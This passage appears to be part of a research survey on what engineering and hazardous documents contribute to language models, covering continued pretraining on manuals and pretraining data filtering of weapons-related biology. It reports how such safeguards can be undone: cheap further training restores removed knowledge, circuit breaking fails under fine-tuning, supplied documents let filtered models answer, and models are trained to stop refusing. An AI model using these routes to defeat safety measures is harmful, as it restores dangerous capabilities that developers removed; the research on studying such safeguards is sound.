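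| Bug reports | 42.2 → 42.8 | 39.7 → 50.1 | 56.9 → 65.8 |
| General circuit design | 47.9 → 49.5 | 55.5 → 56.8 | 67.0 → 71.7 |
| MMLU | 45.7 → 44.6 | 55.4 → 53.4 | 68.6 → 69.4 |

The models improved most on questions about Nvidia's own designs, which were unlikely to have been in their earlier training data, and much less on general circuit design, which public textbooks cover. The two smaller models lost one or two points on MMLU, while the largest gained slightly. The same training did more harm when the team applied it to a model already trained for chat. That model then followed instructions so poorly that it was useless for the intended tasks.

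The team also compared further training with retrieval. Nvidia's designers wrote 88 questions about specifications, test systems and build tools, and human evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 7. Two of the 70-billion-parameter models had the same general training in conversation and differed mainly in whether they had first trained on Nvidia's data. Without retrieval, the original model averaged 1.99 and the further-trained one 5.12. With retrieval, they averaged 3.46 and 5.68. Further training helped much more than retrieval, and the combination did best. Retrieval worked less well when no single passage clearly contained the answer, which Liu and colleagues say is more often the case with engineers' real questions.

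Writing scripts for an in-house design tool was a harder test, because a script fails if it uses the wrong command names. On the easiest tasks, GPT-4 and the original Llama model never succeeded, even with five attempts at each task. Continued pretraining raised the success rate to 19%, adding training examples written by Nvidia's experts brought it to 49%, and adding retrieval brought it to 77%. The documents and code thus account for only part of the final result. Their exact share is unknown because the team did not try the expert examples on a model without continued pretraining.

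On the 25 hardest tasks, however, retrieval lowered the average mark from 3.6 out of 10 to 2.3. These tasks came from engineers' real work and required combining several commands. Descriptions of individual commands apparently didn't help the model combine them, and may have distracted it.

Further training made almost no difference to summaries of bug reports. The average rating for technical summaries rose from 4.95 to 5.00 out of 7, and the rating for managerial summaries stayed at 5.35. GPT-4 scored above 6 on both without any of Nvidia's training. Liu and colleagues suggest that summarising needs little specialised knowledge because the bug report contains most of the necessary information.

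### Process plants, factories and 3D printing

Three other studies are closer to industrial engineering, but their tests are further from answering an engineer's question.

*Efficient Domain-adaptive Continual Pretraining for the Process Industry in the German Language* (Zhukova, Matt and Gipp, 2025) uses shift logs, the short notes that staff at chemical and pharmaceutical plants write about events and tasks. Its model, GBERT, has fewer than 150 million parameters. It learns by filling in hidden words and does not write answers. The researchers used it to search 330,000 documents from seven plant logbooks and scored it on how highly it ranked the relevant ones for 205 queries.

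The original model scored 18.24. Standard further training on 10.3 gigabytes of German dissertations, patents, encyclopedia articles and regulations raised this to 27.41. The researchers' method added similar passages to each of just 10,000 log entries, and training on the resulting 0.18 gigabytes of text produced a score of 35.28. The paper's headline improvement of 28.7% is relative to standard further training, and the improvement over the original model is 93%.

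Both comparisons overstate the method's benefit because the original model had not yet been trained to search. After the researchers trained each version to search, the original scored 58.45 and theirs scored 59.13, a lead of only 0.68 points. Two other further-trained versions scored below the original. A general-purpose search model of similar size from IBM scored 58.18 with no training on the process industry. Some documents in the search test may also have appeared in the training text, which would favour the further-trained models.

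For *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) further trained RoBERTa, another small model that fills in hidden words, on manufacturing text. They used software to select about 10 billion tokens from a large web corpus, then removed near-duplicates. Across six tests of labeling terms such as materials and chemicals in technical writing, the model's average score rose from 80.37 to 82.63 out of 100. DeBERTaV3, a newer general model without the extra manufacturing text, scored 81.48, about half as large an improvement over RoBERTa.

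On GLUE, a set of general language tests, the score fell from 86.35 to 81.78. This is a larger loss than Nvidia's, but some of it may come from differences in testing, because Armingaud and Besançon measured their own model and took RoBERTa's score from its original paper.

In their work, removing near-duplicates eliminated about 80% of the documents, yet the model trained on the remainder scored slightly higher than one trained on the full set (82.63 against 82.45). Most of the documents therefore added no measurable benefit beyond that of the others.

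For *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) collected 1,704 open-access journal articles on 3D printing, containing about 29 million tokens. After further training, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved from about 88% to 93% on 127 multiple-choice questions, or roughly six more correct answers. The newer 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did best on this test before any further training, and training on the articles didn't improve its score.

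On a short-answer test of the same subject, Gemma 4 earned more than 75 of 127 points, while the smaller models earned only about 15, even after training on the articles. The 12-billion-parameter model could pick the correct answer about nine times out of ten on the multiple-choice test but could seldom produce one itself, so its multiple-choice score alone would have made it look nearly expert.

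### What determines the size of the gain

How much a model already knows about the material seems to matter most. At Nvidia, the same training had a large effect on questions about internal designs and a small one on questions about public circuit theory. GPT-4 scored 79.0% on general circuit design, better than the largest further-trained model, but only 58.4% on Nvidia's own designs, where that model scored 76.6%. A strong general model can do well on a public subject without extra training, but it cannot deduce the arbitrary names and settings of a private system. The tests may have differed in difficulty, so the size of the difference between public and private material is uncertain, but its direction is convincing.

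**A stronger original model** has often learned the material already, as Gemma 4 apparently had, so adding the documents helps it less. But when the material is new, a stronger model can learn more from it. On Nvidia's designs, the two larger Llama models gained about 24 points each, compared with 16 for the smallest.

An extreme case is a model with no earlier training. In *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on a single public textbook about CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. They wanted to show that a nuclear company could build a model on its own computers without sending confidential data elsewhere. The model learned terms such as "nuclear force" and "Darlington", the name of a power station in Ontario, but its sentences often lost coherence after a few words. The researchers did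 not formally test it, and they suggest starting from a pretrained model next time.

This helps explain why continued pretraining works, although it was not itself continued pretraining. A model trained only on a few hundred documents learns little more than vocabulary, but the same documents can be useful to a model that has already learned to read, write and reason from a vast amount of other text. How much a technical document contributes therefore depends heavily on the rest of the corpus.

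The benefit of further training also depends on the task. It helped most when the model had to recall something specific, such as a product's features or a command's name. It helped little when the question already contained the necessary information, as with the bug reports, or when the hard part was drawing a conclusion, as with Hitachi's support questions. This fits the attribution finding that answers to reasoning questions depend less on individual documents than answers to factual questions do.

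Reasoning may be less of an obstacle now, because current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies. Hitachi's 39% therefore probably doesn't show how much the same manuals would help a model released today. Better reasoning could make the manuals more valuable, since a model that draws the right conclusions can do more with the facts. It could also make a search tool more effective, which would reduce the need to store those facts in the weights. Tsunokake and colleagues did not test models trained specifically to reason, and they warn that further training might damage that ability.

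These conclusions come from small tests, most of which the researchers designed or selected themselves. Hitachi's main result comes from ten questions about one product, each asked ten times. The repetition makes the score on those questions more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would do on others. Nvidia used 30 bug reports, and the German study's 205 queries came from only seven logbooks. In several cases a company tested a model on its own product, and companies have little reason to publish failed projects.

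The choice of baseline can change the result even more, as the German search scores showed. Armingaud and Besançon also tested an earlier manufacturing model, ManuBERT, and could not reproduce its published results with the public version. That version scored 82.60 on a test of manufacturing terms, almost the same as the general RoBERTa model's 82.48.

### Why later training is an imperfect guide to the original corpus

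The gain from continued pretraining on engineering documents could be larger or smaller than what those documents would contribute, or have contributed, as part of the original corpus.

The effect could be larger because later training is so concentrated. Hitachi's manuals made up a substantial share of the text in the further training, and the model was trained on them several times, then on thousands of practice questions. In a corpus the size of the one Armingaud and Besançon filtered, about 15 trillion tokens of web text, Hitachi's 18.3 million tokens would be about one part in 800,000. A model trained on them once, scattered among everything else, might retain very little. Hitachi publishes JP1 manuals online, so the original Qwen model's pretraining data may have included some of them, but the model still had trouble recalling the facts.

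The gain in a before-and-after comparison could also be smaller than the contribution of the documents in the original corpus. If a model has already learned a subject from its corpus, adding more documents on that subject will have little effect. The small improvement in general circuit design at Nvidia does not show that public engineering text is unimportant, because the original model may have learned the subject from the large amount of such text in its corpus.

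The timing of specialised text in training also affects how well a model learns it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a paper from the company DatologyAI, tested this on models with a billion parameters, using about 300 million tokens each of chemistry, mathematical proofs and symbolic music. One set of models trained on general text first and on the specialised text only at the end. The other set also had the specialised text mixed in throughout pretraining, as a small share of the data. On unseen text from the same fields, early exposure reduced prediction error by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. These reductions are small, but accuracy on a mathematics test rose by as much as six percentage points.

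The researchers attribute the smaller chemistry result to the similarity between chemistry writing and ordinary web text. If they are right, adding documents at the end of training replaces early exposure least well when the subject is rare in the corpus, as niche engineering probably is. However, the models with early exposure also saw the specialised text many more times in total, so the experiment does not separate the effects of timing and repetition.

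Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* by holding total exposure fixed. Their models saw a collection of music text exactly once, partly during pretraining and partly in a separate stage afterwards. They then trained on chemistry, which made them forget some of the music. Models that had seen more of the music text early did worse on it at first, but better after the chemistry training. In another experiment, every model trained on the music text until its score stopped improving. Early exposure then made almost no difference to the immediate score, but still reduced later forgetting. Most of these models had only 135 million parameters, but early exposure also reduced forgetting in models with a billion.

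Two models can therefore score the same immediately after training and retain different amounts later. Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to make it a helpful assistant, so how much it retains affects what users get. The engineering studies tested their models soon after adding the documents. Some of the gains they measured might fade with more training on other subjects, while knowledge from the original corpus might last longer.

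## Removing whole documents before training

Researchers can use continued pretraining to measure what documents add to a finished model. To measure what the documents contribute as part of the original corpus, they have to leave them out and train again from the beginning. Two groups published such experiments in August 2025, one at the AI company Anthropic and the other with researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Both targeted weapons-related science rather than engineering documents, so their results apply to industrial knowledge only by analogy, but the same method would work for a collection of manuals.

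### Two models, one difference

The researchers train one model on the full corpus and another on a filtered copy, with the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens. They test both models in the target and retained domains. This is the comparison in the contribution formula, where d is everything the filter removes.

A good filter greatly lowers a model's performance in the target domain and barely lowers it in the retained domain. Because researchers choose what to remove and keep everything else the same, a large gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is good evidence that removing the documents caused it.

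Small gaps are harder to interpret, because two training runs can differ slightly by chance. Repeating each run several times would help, but it costs too much. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model for each version of their filter. Each model took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered all their pretraining runs.

The researchers also have to make up for the text they remove. In the Anthropic experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) started from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered corpora had the same number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues instead repeated a little of the remaining text. In one version of their filter, they also replaced some removed documents with similar ones that had passed a second check, to keep the share of scientific text about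 the same. A model can learn from the replacements too, so a slight improvement on a general test does not mean that the removed text harmed learning.

### How a filter chooses documents

A corpus of hundreds of millions of documents is too large for people to read, so filters usually work in stages, starting with the one that takes the least compute. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that starts with a word list. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 biology papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. The researchers kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled collection, which left 6,178 terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further review.

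The next stage is a classifier, a smaller model that learns from labelled examples and gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target documents but also removes more harmless ones. Together, the two filtering stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

When documents on the target subject are rare, a filter can remove far more harmless documents than target ones. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million concern the target subject. A strict filter that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest removes 980 target documents and 49,950 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the removed documents concern the target subject. A looser filter that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% removes 800 target documents and 9,990 harmless ones. It keeps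 about 40,000 more harmless documents but leaves 200 target documents in the corpus. If those contain the same facts as the removed ones, the model may still learn those facts.

In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the target documents. When the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents the list flagged were target documents. More than a third of the documents in that test were target documents, a far higher share than in any real corpus.

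Comparing two versions of the filter gives a better guide to the real corpus. The word list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier and removing only documents that scored above 0.5 cut this to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents removed by the word list were harmless. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and for most of their experiments they used the word list alone or a much lower threshold.

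A random sample of the removed documents included a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a question from a programmers' forum about protecting compiled .NET software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues think most of the text their filter took from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was harmless. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, is therefore too generous in describing the filter as removing only relevant material. A filter aimed at biology can evidently remove software engineering text by accident. Conversely, a mostly useful document may contain a few unwanted passages, which is why *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes removing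 smaller pieces of text.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it, ranging from a simple list of names to large language models. The two most accurate relied on a "constitution", a written account of what counts as harmful. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model instructed to flag text that violated the constitution. The other was a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

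To compare the classifiers, the researchers needed documents that they already knew to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers scored most of the classifiers with

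F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is now the share of flagged documents that are harmful and R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the smaller model 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the smaller model to scan it. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the two models. It was the worst of the three filters they used for pretraining, slightly raising the new model's WMDP score instead of lowering it.

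Chen and colleagues suspect that the generated documents were too unlike real ones. Neat answers to exam questions are probably easier to classify than long papers or web pages in which a few harmful sentences are scattered among many harmless ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in written instructions and easier to learn from examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have found the generated text unusually easy to classify because a version of itself had written it. If it reviewed only what the smaller model had flagged in the two-step filter, it could only return documents to the corpus, and it may have returned harmful ones. A classifier for industrial documents could fail in the same way if its developers tested it only on invented manuals.

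The researchers therefore used the smaller model alone. At the threshold they selected, the filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP and the unfiltered one 33.7%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the calculation behind the headline result is

- unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance;
- filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance;
- relative fall: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Accuracy falls by only 2.9 percentage points in absolute terms. The relative fall is a third because the unfiltered model was already close to chance. For a model that started at 70%, the same 2.9 points would be a relative fall of about 6%.

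The effect is small but probably real. The scores differ by 2.9 points, a relative fall of 33%. If the 0.4-point margin on each score is an independent standard error, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the difference and five to six percentage points for the relative fall. However, the researchers tried several thresholds, and reporting the one that looks best tends to overstate the effect.

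Tests of prose, code, general knowledge, natural science and mathematics showed no significant loss at that threshold, although the mathematics results varied more between thresholds. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report how much text the filter removed, so readers cannot estimate from their results how much a given quantity of documents contributed.

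### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues published far more detail about their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final training stage for which developers select higher-quality text. Half of this annealing text came from web pages, and the other half was a mix of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and examples of questions and instructions.

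The strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining documents the same way but added the classifier for the annealing documents, removing 4.96% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
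| WMDP biology, without the questions that models could guess | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP biology, without showing the choices | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

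Both filters cut the target scores substantially. When the answer choices were not shown, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They still scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, even after the guessable ones were removed. The filtered models may have learned some biology from documents the filter missed or from general science, and the test probably still contained some shortcuts.

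A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them hardly changed. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge of the subject rather than practice with the format.

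The general scores changed much less. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter barely lowered it and appeared to raise the LAMBADA score by seven points. That gain is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.9%, which would reduce the gain to about two points. PIQA is the general test closest to engineering, but it covers everyday objects, so a model could keep its PIQA score while losing most of its knowledge of industrial equipment.

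O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much harmless text did so little damage. They concluded that developers should usually worry more about filtering too little than too much. Their results support this for general ability, but broad tests contain few questions that depend on any one niche document, so a filter could remove the only manual for a rare machine without changing the scores.

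### Training on deliberate errors

The same team tried adding false information as well as removing true information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the biology papers. One had errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced much of the content with muddled school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing text, expecting them to make the filtered models even less accurate.

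Training the models on false documents mostly didn't work. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material later, at least on multiple-choice questions, but on other measures the false documents raised scores more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text with the vocabulary and style of biology helped the models find shortcuts in the test. They also think the errors were too haphazard to form a consistent set of false beliefs, because the rewriting model altered each document separately.

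This failed experiment makes it harder to tell what a document contributes to a model. If a document full of errors can raise a model's score, some of the benefit of an accurate document may also come from its vocabulary and style rather than its facts. The versions with subtle errors kept elementary biology intact, so they may have taught something true as well. A useful control for engineering documents would be a set of manuals with correct terms but wrong values.

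### Why the effects differ

The filters that O'Brien and colleagues used lowered the score on the full set of WMDP biology questions by 12 to 13 points, about four times the fall in Anthropic's experiment. The relative reductions are closer. Their unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance. The strong filter removed 12.9 of those points, or 46%, and the weak filter removed 42%, compared with 33% in Anthropic's experiment. Much of the absolute difference therefore reflects how far above chance each unfiltered model scored. O'Brien and colleagues kept training until their unfiltered model passed 50% on the test, and they chose annealing text with extra science partly to reach that score.

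Question format matters even more. When the test left out the answer choices, the weak filter removed 84% of the score above chance, and the strong filter removed all of it. It is not known how Anthropic's models would have scored in that format.

Another likely reason is that one filter matched the test more closely. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list and classifier from the collection of papers that the WMDP biology questions came from. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic targeted text that was actually harmful, across several kinds of weapon. Because WMDP asks about related but safer facts, a precise filter could remove much of the harmful text and still leave the model able to answer many of the questions. A smaller fall on WMDP therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's filter was less effective at removing harmful text.

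Model size may also affect how well filtering works, though Anthropic has not disclosed the size of its model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that filtering became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

OpenAI reported a less encouraging result in the same month. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the open-weight model gpt-oss, whose biology-related training data OpenAI had reduced, with o4-mini, whose data it had not reduced in the same way. The two had similar general ability. The researchers trained both to stop refusing requests and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. Any advantage it had was no larger than the general trend would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

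O'Brien, who co-led the filtering study, finds this result hard to reconcile with the two positive ones. The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence because the models were not otherwise identical, and another difference in their training could have hidden the effect of the data. It may also show that removing only some of the documents achieves little when many repeat the same facts.

### Training the knowledge back in

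O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether later training could restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models on the labelled biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's score. Recovery was much faster in models that had learned the material and then received circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject. Training on even ordinary encyclopedia text weakened that safeguard, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

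The result suggests that filtering left the models without the knowledge, while circuit breaking only made it harder to reach. The filtered model still learned during further training, though more slowly. The result therefore does not support the claim by Stephen Casper, the study's other lead author, in the press release that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

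Three studies from late 2026 examine how well filtering resists further training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training run of this length now costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable documents and the necessary skills. In the paper's own paired experiments, on models trained on protein sequences instead of text, the cost of restoring the lost performance rose with model size but was about $80 for the largest. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the models from the biology study and argues that differences in how fast they relearn may have little to do with the information that filtering removed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) finds that filtering resists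 further training better than removing knowledge afterwards does, and that actively suppressing the knowledge during pretraining resists it better still.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not much training. They think the scarcity of good documents may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing, since expert-made collections like WMDP's are expensive to produce. This argument is weaker for industrial knowledge, because a company that makes or operates equipment already has the manuals, and Hitachi's experiment used only 18 million tokens to teach a model about one product. A legitimate user could likewise train a model on such manuals to restore what a general filter had removed.

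### Supplying the missing document

Filtered models can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. In the test with biology abstracts, they did little better than chance without the abstracts but came close to the unfiltered model with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both the supplied text and knowledge in the weights.

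Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend using it with filtering. But none of the safeguards they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

Filtering a public, easily found manual out of the corpus offers little protection, and a legitimate user with a search tool loses little. Filtering would have a larger effect on a model without a search tool.

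However, the experiment with abstracts was about the easiest possible case for retrieval. The researchers supplied the right text every time, each abstract was short, and they had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the abstract. A plant manual may run to hundreds of pages, with the answer split between a table and a drawing. The search tool also has to find the relevant text first, and this often seems to have been the problem in Hitachi's study. A model that has never learned a field's vocabulary might choose worse search terms or fail to recognise a relevant passage. Filtering could therefore still weaken a model's answers about public manuals, but neither study tested this.

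Developers could also make use of the open-book result. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could connect it to a library of dual-use documents for trusted users only. A verified plant engineer, for example, would have access to the manuals. This would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can supply their own documents.

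### Engineering documents and practical work

Neither group removed a set of engineering documents and measured the effect. Doing so would first require a good definition of which documents to remove. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats and another 66,360 on general biology. WMDP provides no such collection for process engineering or industrial control. The word list would also be harder to build because much industrial vocabulary is ordinary. Few of these words would pass a rule like the 40% one, and a looser rule would remove many ordinary engineering documents.

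O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, such as engineering facts, but not general tendencies, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. When they tested a small model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, it was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than an unfiltered one. If they are right, filtering could remove knowledge of one machine's settings but not the habit of checking simple causes before complicated ones. That would fit the attribution results for facts and reasoning.

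A strong enough model might also work out the missing facts. In an online discussion with O'Brien, a reader objected that general science, news and fiction contain scattered traces of almost any removed subject, and that a model might piece them together. The reader doubted that the models of 2025 could do this but expected later ones to be better at it. The objection is stronger now that models can solve hard research problems. It is most convincing for knowledge that follows from physical principles and least convincing for arbitrary details, such as the code a controller displays when a sensor fails. Neither study tested models strong enough to settle the question.

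Both groups measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They did not ask the models to diagnose a fault over several hours, use software tools or write a plan for an expert to judge, and neither used human participants. Their scores therefore cannot show whether a model that loses a few facts is more likely to fail a long task completely, because one wrong step can ruin the rest, or to do just as well, because it might be able to look up each fact when it needs it.

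The closest thing to a practical comparison comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, K3, completed 33.3%, so removing the material reduced the improvement by only about a sixth.

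These were practical tasks, and the model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in the biology study. But this was probably not a test of pretraining data. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot removed the material from that later stage, and the weights still contained whatever K3 had learned about software flaws in pretraining.

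## Finer filters, larger models and other kinds of data

A finer filter might spare much of the harmless text that a document filter discards. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, to test whether filtering's effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. Models this small know too little about dangerous subjects for a drop in that knowledge to be measurable, so the researchers chose medicine as the domain to remove and biology as the nearby domain to retain.

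### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, while a token filter can take out a single sentence, such as one explaining why a pump kept failing in a news report about a factory closure. Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering, called loss masking and removal. With loss masking, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the tokens. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the text.

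Medical content was widely scattered. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document would therefore have removed about as much non-medical text as medical text, and kept all the medical text in the documents the classifier didn't flag.

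To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. When the methods reduced the models' medical ability equally, token filtering reduced their ability in biology less.

Glarou and Jaggi later ran both kinds of filter in a study of medicine and found a less clear advantage for token filtering. At about a billion parameters, with each filter removing 20% of the text, token filtering raised the model's loss on correct medical answers by 3.04 and on correct biology answers by 1.01. Document filtering raised them by 1.27 and 0.44. Token filtering had a much stronger effect, but both filters raised the loss on biology about a third as much as the loss on medicine. They tested only one setting of each filter at that size, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does suggest that a finer filter still harms a closely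 related subject.

### Effective compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the strength of a filter as an effective compute slowdown. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. The slowdown compares the compute spent on the filtered model with the compute that an unfiltered model would need to predict the target text equally well:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

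In an example with invented numbers, unfiltered models reach a loss of 3.4 on medical text with 1 unit of compute, 3.0 with 10 units, 2.6 with 100 and 2.2 with 1,000. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.0. An unfiltered model needs 10 units to match it, so the slowdown is 100-fold. If the filtered model's loss were 3.4, the slowdown would be 1,000-fold. Each 0.4 reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute in this example, so a moderate difference in loss can produce a large difference in slowdown.

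For the largest model, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. As the example shows, the difference between them doesn't mean that token removal took away 200 times as much knowledge.

The 7,000 figure is also less certain than it looks, because it probably depends on extending the curve beyond the models the researchers measured. They increased training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the main series. The large gap between the two filters does not depend on extending the curve.

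Filtering worked best when it started at the beginning of training. Starting 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

### What the filtered models could still answer

Loss masking works by not training the model to predict medical tokens, so loss on medical text is a somewhat unfair test of it. The researchers therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. After either kind of filtering, the models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Scores on other subjects hardly changed, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

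The two kinds of filter differed more when the models had to write their own answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged their replies to commonly searched health questions. Token filtering made the replies far less relevant and coherent. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold fall in correctness in one part of their paper and a fall of up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering did less damage, and answers to ordinary non-medical requests got only slightly worse with any of the filters.

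The sample answers show how basic the missing knowledge was. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures, because they had kept the everyday meaning of "cold" but lost the medical one. Engineering also gives many everyday words a technical meaning. In a plant, for example, a "trip" is an automatic shutdown. A model trained without engineering text might therefore misread the question itself.

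### Whether filtered models can learn to refuse

Developers usually train models to decline dangerous requests after pretraining, and some earlier research had suggested that filtering the pretraining data could make this harder. Models were worse at recognising toxic text when their pretraining data contained less of it. A model pretrained without material on a hazardous subject might likewise fail to recognise requests about it.

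To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then gave them questions they had not seen. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not noticeably refuse more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

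The researchers suggest that token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic text uses familiar words in unpleasant ways. As their explanation implies, small models trained with token filtering were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease in a further test, although they could tell medicine from everything else.

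A model trained in this way could probably learn to refuse every question about industrial controllers. For dual-use subjects, developers usually want a model to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. This model might not learn to refuse requests to sabotage a controller while answering requests to repair one, because both use the same vocabulary and the model would have too little knowledge to tell them apart.

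### Why the gap widens in larger models

The effect of filtering also grows with model size outside medicine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a now fairly rare programming language, using models of up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers chose Lisp to represent a specialised or private collection of code, which makes it one of the nearest substitutes for niche engineering documentation in any filtering experiment. In their test of model size, they kept the virology papers and removed the other three subjects. As the models got larger, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest.

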